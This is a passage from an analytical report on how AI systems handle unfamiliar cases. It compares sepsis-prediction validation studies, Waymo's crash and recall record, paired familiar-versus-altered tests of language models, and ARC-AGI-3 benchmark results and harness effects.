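The 60% figure is generous because it excludes patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of their first hour. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

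Wong and Currey's team suggest that the model finds sepsis more easily when the sepsis begins before the patient reaches hospital, and has more trouble with the complex patients whom specialist centres treat. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report results that support this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the scores. For predictions covering the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Accuracy didn't drift over the study's six months, during which there was no dramatic change in the patients.

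The mix of patients also affects the AUC. Over whole encounters, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of those patients are easy to rank below somebody with sepsis, so a hospital that sees many of them will get a higher AUC from the same model. Some of the variation between hospitals may therefore reflect how many easy cases each one has rather than novelty.

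These results are averages over thousands of people, so they don't show how well the model works for unusual patients. It might miss an ordinary pneumonia in a familiar hospital and catch a rare infection in a new one. To find out, researchers would have to identify the patients who least resemble the training data and compare how often the model misses illness in them and in other patients. The intensive-care result comes closest to this comparison, but intensive-care patients aren't necessarily rare in the data just because they are sicker.

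### One stay, many predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes makes dozens or hundreds of predictions about one patient, so evaluators have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice affects measured accuracy, using the first version's alerts in two Houston emergency departments. The share of correct alerts was 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if the patient could have sepsis at any point in the encounter. The higher figure includes many late alerts, because in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

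*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the second version's predictions for the same 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each stay once gave an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. These fell to 0.62 and about 4% when predictions were judged hour by hour.

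The positive predictive value falls because sepsis in the next few hours is much rarer than sepsis at some point in a stay. Of 1,000 stays, about 33 involve sepsis. The model flags 20 of those and 120 of the others, so one flagged patient in seven has sepsis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff check the scores every hour. Each of the 20 patients is above the threshold for two checks before sepsis begins, and each of the 120 is above it for eight checks before the score drops or the patient goes home. The checks produce 40 correct alarms and 960 false ones, so 4% of alarms are correct, although the patients and the model are the same.

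The AUC falls because the two analyses compare different scores and patients; the base rate doesn't affect it. The analysis by stay represents a patient with sepsis by their highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began, which leaves out any false alarms from earlier days. It represents a patient without sepsis by the highest score of their whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left few chances for a high score. The hourly analysis counts the earlier false alarms and compares only patients still in hospital at that hour, after many of the easiest cases have gone home.

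The size of this drop varies. Dutta and colleagues found a fall only from 0.89 to 0.84, but they used a locally trained model, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, so their result does not measure how well the model distinguishes new arrivals from long-stay patients. Their figure of 0.62 comes from a preprint covering one health system. The low positive predictive value has wider support, since Wong and Currey's team found values of 3% to 5% for sepsis within 12 hours at all four of their sites.

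The figure a hospital needs depends on how it uses alerts. The figure by stay suits a hospital that adds patients to a watch list, but a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now needs the hourly figure. In the four health systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours, compared with four to eight for each case at any time in the stay.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to keep the number manageable. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study, although they found that most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had muted the alerts closer to its onset.

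### What the next hospital should expect

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies of sepsis models other than Epic's. The average AUC was 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.887 to 0.933. This interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. A manager who wants to estimate the result in their own hospital needs the prediction interval, which gives the range for a comparable model in a new setting and ran from 0.660 to 0.983.

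Lee and colleagues calculated it on the log-odds scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which keeps the limits between 0 and 1:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here, SE is the uncertainty about the average, τ² is how much the true results vary between settings, and t is a multiplier of about 2.04 for this number of studies. The average is 2.35 on this scale, τ² is 0.665, and SE is about 0.14, calculated from the confidence interval. The limits are then 0.67 and 4.03, which convert back to AUCs of 0.66 and 0.98.

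More studies would reduce SE but not τ. If the average and τ stayed the same, the interval would run from 0.68 to 0.98 even with an unlimited number of studies, and about one new setting in eight would have an AUC below 0.80.

The interval covers different models, definitions of sepsis and kinds of ward, so it doesn't measure how one product's performance varies between hospitals. The average is also likely to overstate the models' performance, because most of the studies tested a model on data from the place where its developers built it.

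Measured by stay, Epic's second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across the six health systems in the three studies from 2026. Results from outside tests of the first version varied more, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as Tuttle and colleagues note. Five of the six health systems had adapted the second version to their own patients, but Tuttle and colleagues got their 0.86 without doing so. A hospital that installs the second version can reasonably expect it to rank patients fairly well over a whole stay. But the hospital can't tell in advance what share of the alarms will be right, since that share varied twofold across four health systems even when the proportion of cases caught was the same. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

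## Driverless cars on ordinary roads and in rare events

Public records on driverless cars are better than those on hospital software. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Researchers can therefore compare the crash rate per mile of Waymo's cars with that of human drivers. They can't do the same for Waymo's American competitors, which publish few mileage figures or none.

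### Waymo's crash record

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark. They built the benchmark from state records of mileage and police-reported crashes, and added an estimate of the crashes that drivers never report. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano's team found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

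Waymo's own staff wrote these papers, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Their check still relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

Their main difficulty was that companies had to report trivial contacts, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. For the human benchmark, the researchers used police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

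| Worst injury in the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 63% lower (51% to 73%) |
| Injury, not fatal | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | too few to compare |
| Unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 28% lower (66% lower to 50% higher) |
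| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |

Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Equally dangerous driverless cars would have had a one-in-three chance of having none, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that the cars kill fewer people. Showing that would take far more miles.

The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. If crashes occur at random, it is compatible with a true rate between a quarter of the human rate and four times the human rate. The same calculation gives a range of 4% to 56% below the human rate for San Francisco and 66% to 83% below it for Phoenix, so the reduction probably differs between those two cities.

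Most of that difference comes from the human benchmark. Human drivers in San Francisco had about half as many police-reported crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but almost as many injury crashes. Minor crashes may be less likely to end up in police records in San Francisco. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix.

Teoh and colleagues give two reasons for caution about their own result. First, a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car safe, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Second, nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Kusano and colleagues reply that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the population. Teoh and colleagues accept this, but point out that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis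 add traffic. Empty cars can't explain why crashes without any injury were 63% rarer.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human drivers in newer cars with modern driver aids.

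### Failures in unusual conditions

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The person employed to supervise the car from the driver's seat wasn't watching the road.

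Uber's programme closed after the crash. The programme at Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, also closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's failures have been less severe but have recurred in several kinds of unusual situation.

**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo car drove past the front and the whole left side of a stopped bus, near children who were getting off. Waymo's cars reacted to buses but sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Software released from 20 August 2025 had the fault, as *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports, and Waymo released a correction on 5 November.

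Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had updated the whole fleet by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. But the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The update didn't end the problem, though more miles and closer attention from schools could account for some of the later reports.

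On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. Early in the power cut, most cars got through. By evening there were more requests than the staff could answer, and cars stood in the road waiting.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The 829 Waymo cars in the affected area also stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Most then drove on without anyone having to retrieve them, but a stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. One city employee spent 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold.

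The software had a rule for dark traffic signals, but the fleet had never met so many at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, which gave the company false reassurance. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called the hotline five times during an earlier emergency without getting an effective response.

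Waymo has since updated its cars so that it can notify them all of a regional power cut. They can then cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed down but drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

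Waymo's next recall, in June, followed at least 13 incidents in which its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco. The company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

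Some federal investigations concern situations that are hard for any driver. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

### Why the average hides these failures

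These failures barely affect the crash rate, partly because most of them weren't crashes but incidents such as illegally passing a school bus or blocking an ambulance.

The other reason is that the situations are rare. Suppose a fault causes one additional crash every ten million miles. Waymo's rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, which is still 66% below the human rate. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have such a crash once in a thousand years. By spring 2026, Waymo's fleet was covering more than four million miles a week (EVwire, 2026), so it would have one about every two and a half weeks. NHTSA (2025) reasoned similarly when it opened the school-bus investigation. Waymo's cars were then driving two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other incidents like the one in Atlanta.

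To judge how driverless cars behave around school buses, a city needs their failure rate in this kind of novel case, measured as failures per stopped bus. Crash reports can't supply that rate because they don't record the buses that a car passed or waited for without a collision. To compare the cars fairly with human drivers, the city would also need to know how often people pass stopped buses illegally.

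### How one event can stop a whole fleet

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that one of them handles badly is likely to cause problems for the others. When a human driver misjudges a dark junction, the cause is usually particular to that driver, such as tiredness or inexperience, and the next driver may do better.

Suppose each of *n* cars has a probability *p* of getting stuck on a given day, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ. The average number of stuck cars is *np*, whatever the correlation, but the variance is:

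variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 829 cars and a 1% chance of each getting stuck, about eight get stuck on an average day. If the cars are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0 and the standard deviation is about three, so more than 20 cars would almost never be stuck at once. Even a correlation of 0.01 triples that standard deviation. If ρ is 1, no cars get stuck on 99 days out of 100, and all 829 get stuck on the other day. The average is the same in every case, so the city can't use it to work out which case to prepare for.

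Driverless cars can fail together because they share remote staff as well as software. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 such staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, the cars seldom wait long. At 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, so after one hour a new request has to wait half an hour. Stationary cars then block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggests that this is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

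Human drivers' errors aren't fully independent either, since a power cut or a snowstorm affects everyone on the road, but human drivers don't all wait for advice from the same office. Shared software has the advantage that the company can correct every car with one update, though any fault the update fails to fix remains in all of them.

### The operational design domain

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer allows it to drive, such as particular streets, types of road and weather. Narrowing the domain reduces the share of novel cases the car meets, even if the software doesn't improve. For example, a company that keeps its cars out of heavy rain doesn't need them to drive well in it. Waymo's first response to the flood and the freeway incidents was to narrow this domain.

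Waymo's good record depends partly on these restrictions. The study by Teoh and colleagues doesn't cover freeways, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes it counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. Crashes on slow roads tend to be milder. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit.

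Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar reductions, and conclude that Waymo has stayed about as safe while expanding. Waymo makes the same argument about Atlanta, where it reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). This is good evidence that the cars can handle ordinary traffic in a new city, but much weaker evidence that they can handle closed freeway lanes, which became a problem only once the cars began driving on freeways.

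Restricting cars to a defined domain also doesn't prevent events from changing conditions on an approved street. Either the car or the company then has to recognise that the domain's conditions no longer hold and act quickly. On the day of the power cut, firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road.

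## Language models on familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

Companies that use language models can seldom tell whether a task is unlike those in the training data. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and rarely publish a full list of it, so a question that looks new to a buyer may have appeared on many of the web pages used in training. A hospital that uses a prediction system can usually tell which of its patients are unlike those in the training data, because it knows where and when the developers collected that data.

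Researchers try to get around this with paired tests. They take a question that a model has probably seen and write a second version that it almost certainly hasn't, keeping the required reasoning the same. For *n* such pairs:

gap = (pairs right only in the familiar version − pairs right only in the unfamiliar version) / n

When familiar and new questions aren't paired, they can also differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked three models to design finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string of letters and accept or reject it. The models solved 84% to 90% of problems from textbooks and websites, but only 21% to 59% of newly written ones. One familiar problem asks for a machine that accepts strings whose third-to-last letter is *a*. Its new counterpart moves the condition to the fourth-to-last letter and also forbids *bb* before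 any *a*. The new problem is harder as well as less familiar, so the drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

McCoy and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models do worse on examples unlike most of their training text, according to *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026). *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned short arithmetic problems into 100 templates with changeable names and numbers, and some of its alterations cut accuracy by up to 65%.

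### Removing the right answer from a medical exam

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked them, 68 questions remained in which the replacement was the right choice. In one question, the original answer was "Reassurance", so a model that had worked out that the patient needed only reassurance should have chosen the replacement. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

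| Model | Correct, original version | Correct, altered version | Wrong answers out of 68, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 5 and 11 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 3 and 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 8 and 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 5 and 28 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 10 and 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 13 and 39 |

Bedi's team argues that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42%, as Llama's did, would be unreliable in a clinic, where unusual cases are common. They also argue that a model that really reasoned would have kept its score, because the medical facts hadn't changed.

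The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the alteration changes the task. A test-taker can answer the original question by picking the option that looks best, but has to reject every remaining option to answer the altered one. Suppose a student recognises each wrong option as wrong 90% of the time, independently of the others. On a four-option question, she will reject all three wrong options only 73% of the time, even if she has never memorised an exam question. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how far human scores would have fallen.

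The study is stronger evidence that models differ. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the test, lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. All six are older models, tested in March and April 2025. The estimates are rough because the test had 68 questions, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 points.

### Riddles with the trick taken out

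In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The usual answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. If only five people take an egg, there is no puzzle, since six minus five is one.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) paired 30 well-known riddles with altered versions, changing a few words so that the literal answer became correct. They put each version to nine language models ten times. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. The researchers also gave 100 adults six riddles each. The adults did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

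To check whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

A model can memorise riddles and still solve most altered versions of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost perfectly and solved at least 96% of the originals. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer as Opus, scored 57.4%. A buyer who compared the two Claude models on the original riddles would have picked the one that did worse on the altered versions.

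All nine models answered without extended reasoning (writing out long working before replying). The prompt also asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would perform with time to reconsider.

Text that reads like a riddle nearly always contains a trick, and Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting one could be a sensible statistical guess. But the models were also given the actual wording, and a reader who sees that only five people took an egg doesn't need to guess.

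### Novelty and traps

An altered riddle is unfamiliar, but it also resembles a question with a famous answer that is now wrong. A model can fail on it because it has no experience of the problem or because it has too much experience of a similar one. All of these models can easily subtract five from six, so the altered riddles mostly measure the second kind of failure, which is closely related to shortcut learning.

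People also fall for traps. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions designed to trigger a habitual answer that the details ruled out. In one, a patient who has no brain takes blood thinners, which often appear in exam questions about bleeding in the brain. The four best models scored 48% to 52%, and five doctors averaged 66%. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed, the doctors scored 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. The models date mainly from 2024, so the comparison is more useful as evidence about traps than as a current ranking.

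Traps also occur in ordinary work. For example, a contract may follow a standard template except for one clause that reverses the usual meaning, and a model that has read thousands of standard versions may summarise that clause wrongly. Organisations that handle many near-copies of familiar documents should therefore take the riddle results seriously, but the results are much weaker evidence about documents unlike anything the model has read.

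### Real articles with invented facts

A cleaner test would make the facts unfamiliar without making the task harder or setting a trap. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

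Rules limited the replacements so that the passage still made sense. If an article reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates had to stay in order, and people's ages had to be realistic. An AI system drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours correcting them.

Nine models then answered questions about each version, with the article provided. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed with the facts, every model scored significantly lower on the fictitious version, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The losses were largest on inference questions, which need reasoning that isn't mainly about numbers or dates. One small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, lost 15.7 points on these. Losses on arithmetic questions were smaller and were significant for six of the nine models.

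The models don't seem to have been reciting remembered facts instead of reading the article they were given, because only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers on reasoning questions matched the real article. Some of the losses also had little to do with reasoning, because all nine models did worse even when they only had to find an answer stated in the text. Knowing a subject may make an article about it easier to follow, as it does for people, but Tighidet's team doesn't identify the cause of the losses.

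When the researchers replaced some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced too. A half-invented article contradicts what a model has learned about the people and places it still recognises, while a fully invented one contradicts much less of it. This fits the distinction between novelty and traps, and suggests that conflict with learned facts reduces accuracy more than a lack of them.

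Over all the questions, including those whose answers hadn't changed, the gap was only 1.3 to 5.3 points. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the test, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate nearly doubled, from 4.3% to 7.7%. If a tenth of a company's questions concerned unfamiliar subjects and the same error rates applied, those questions would account for about one error in six. They would deserve more checking, but most errors would still occur in routine work.

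### New questions that caused no detectable drop

Language models sometimes do almost as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave five models 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book and 50 that they had written and never released. Each model answered in English and in Turkish, with its reasoning mode switched on. Accuracy was 98.4% on the published questions and 97.0% on the new ones.

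The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than five points as negligible. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 4.1 points worse on the new questions to 1.3 points better, so the difference counted as negligible. Language made no detectable difference either.

A five-point margin is wide when the models make so few mistakes. They got 8 of 500 answers wrong on the published questions and 15 of 500 on the new ones. Those counts are too small to show a real difference, but they are also consistent with a doubled error rate. The 3.4-point drop that Tighidet and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits inside the interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

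The new genetics questions also covered standard knowledge, and the study compared two separate sets of questions rather than matched pairs. The results are good evidence that these models can answer a newly worded exam question without having memorised it, but they do not show how the models would handle an unfamiliar disease.

The errors that remained were instructive. Five of the ten attempts at a published question gave chromosome 22 as the smallest human chromosome, which textbooks used to teach, though chromosome 21 is smaller. Familiarity probably hurt the models here, because the outdated answer is so common in print. Another five errors came from a new question about a woman whose mother certainly carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The woman had a one-in-two chance of being a carrier before anyone considered her three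 healthy sons. A carrier has a one-in-eight chance of three healthy sons, so by Bayes' rule:

P(carrier | three healthy sons) = (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

This calculation is routine for a genetic counsellor. On each of the five questions answered wrongly more than once, all the wrong answers were the same. This suggests that a second model may not catch the first one's mistake, though five questions are too few to establish it.

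### Room to reason

Rao and colleagues used logic puzzles to separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of an unfamiliar rule. In ordinary logic, "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. The researchers gave unfamiliar names to less common rules, such as BLIF, which is true only when the first part is true and the second is false. Each problem included a complete table of the rule and asked for the result of a chain of operations. For example, if A is true, B is false and C is true, then A BLIF B is true, and (A BLIF B) BLIF C is false.

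With chains of five operations, GPT-4o got 99.5% right with both the familiar and the unfamiliar rules. Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.5% right with the familiar rules and 98.5% with the unfamiliar ones. Renaming a familiar rule made no significant difference for any of the five models at that length.

These results depended on how much the models could write. In an early run, the researchers limited each reply to 256 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-4o scored 98% on one familiar rule but 44% on the same rule under a new name, because it needed more space to work through the unfamiliar version and the limit cut off its answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on the renamed rule. A company that shortens replies to save money could create the same kind of gap without realising it.

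Models don't always write out their working, even when they have room to. On two-step chains, GPT-4o often answered in a few tokens and got only 36% right with one unfamiliar rule. In a smaller test, telling it to show its working raised its score on that rule from 33% to 100%.

Even with plenty of space, Llama 3.1 70B scored lower on unfamiliar rules than on familiar ones, by 11 points at five operations and 28 points at eight. It still scored 96% at eight operations when the familiar rule had a new name, so the unfamiliar rules themselves caused the drop.

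More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap on longer texts. Tighidet and colleagues varied how long GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering questions about their real and fictitious articles. The accuracy gap between the two was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and about 4.4 at the other two, but the differences between settings were not significant. On reasoning questions, a version of OLMo-3 trained to write out its reasoning scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version for real articles and 12.6 points higher for fictitious ones, so the gap widened slightly.

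The type of problem may explain the difference. A logic puzzle supplies a table that a model can consult one step at a time, so a long answer is enough to solve it. To answer an inference question about an article, the model has to judge which facts matter without a table to consult.

### Unfamiliar games

Unlike these paired tests, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a model to discover what the task is. The model plays a turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The games have no familiar versions, so the benchmark measures how well a model handles novelty but not how much worse it does there than on routine work.

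The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a good first-time human player:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human player scores 25%. A model could therefore score 62.7% overall by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human player, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved.

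Scores rose quickly. The best model scored 0.37% at launch, or 0.50% according to ARC Prize's revised April paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup on 3 September. This strongly supports the progress view, because the best models could do almost nothing in these games six months earlier.

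The software around the model, which testers call a harness, greatly affects the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The standard one keeps the notes a model chooses to save, while the other also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with the second, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, which made the model look worse at novel tasks than it was, as the limit on reply length did in the logic test.

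Later scores are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, followed in November by 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. These figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize uses both harnesses.

The games may also have become less novel as a type, even if each one is still new. Opus 5 was the first leading model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If Opus 5 was trained on such puzzles, developers turned a novel kind of problem into a fairly routine one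 within months. That would be progress for anyone with such problems, but the gains would be weaker evidence of how models will handle the next unfamiliar kind.

The gains haven't reached every current model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 81.7% on the second, both of which use static puzzles. It scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. The tests are scored differently, so the size of these drops means little, but other models released that autumn scored above 97% on the same games. A company that uses a small model to save money can't assume it will handle unfamiliar problems as well as the best models do.

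## Whether AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable

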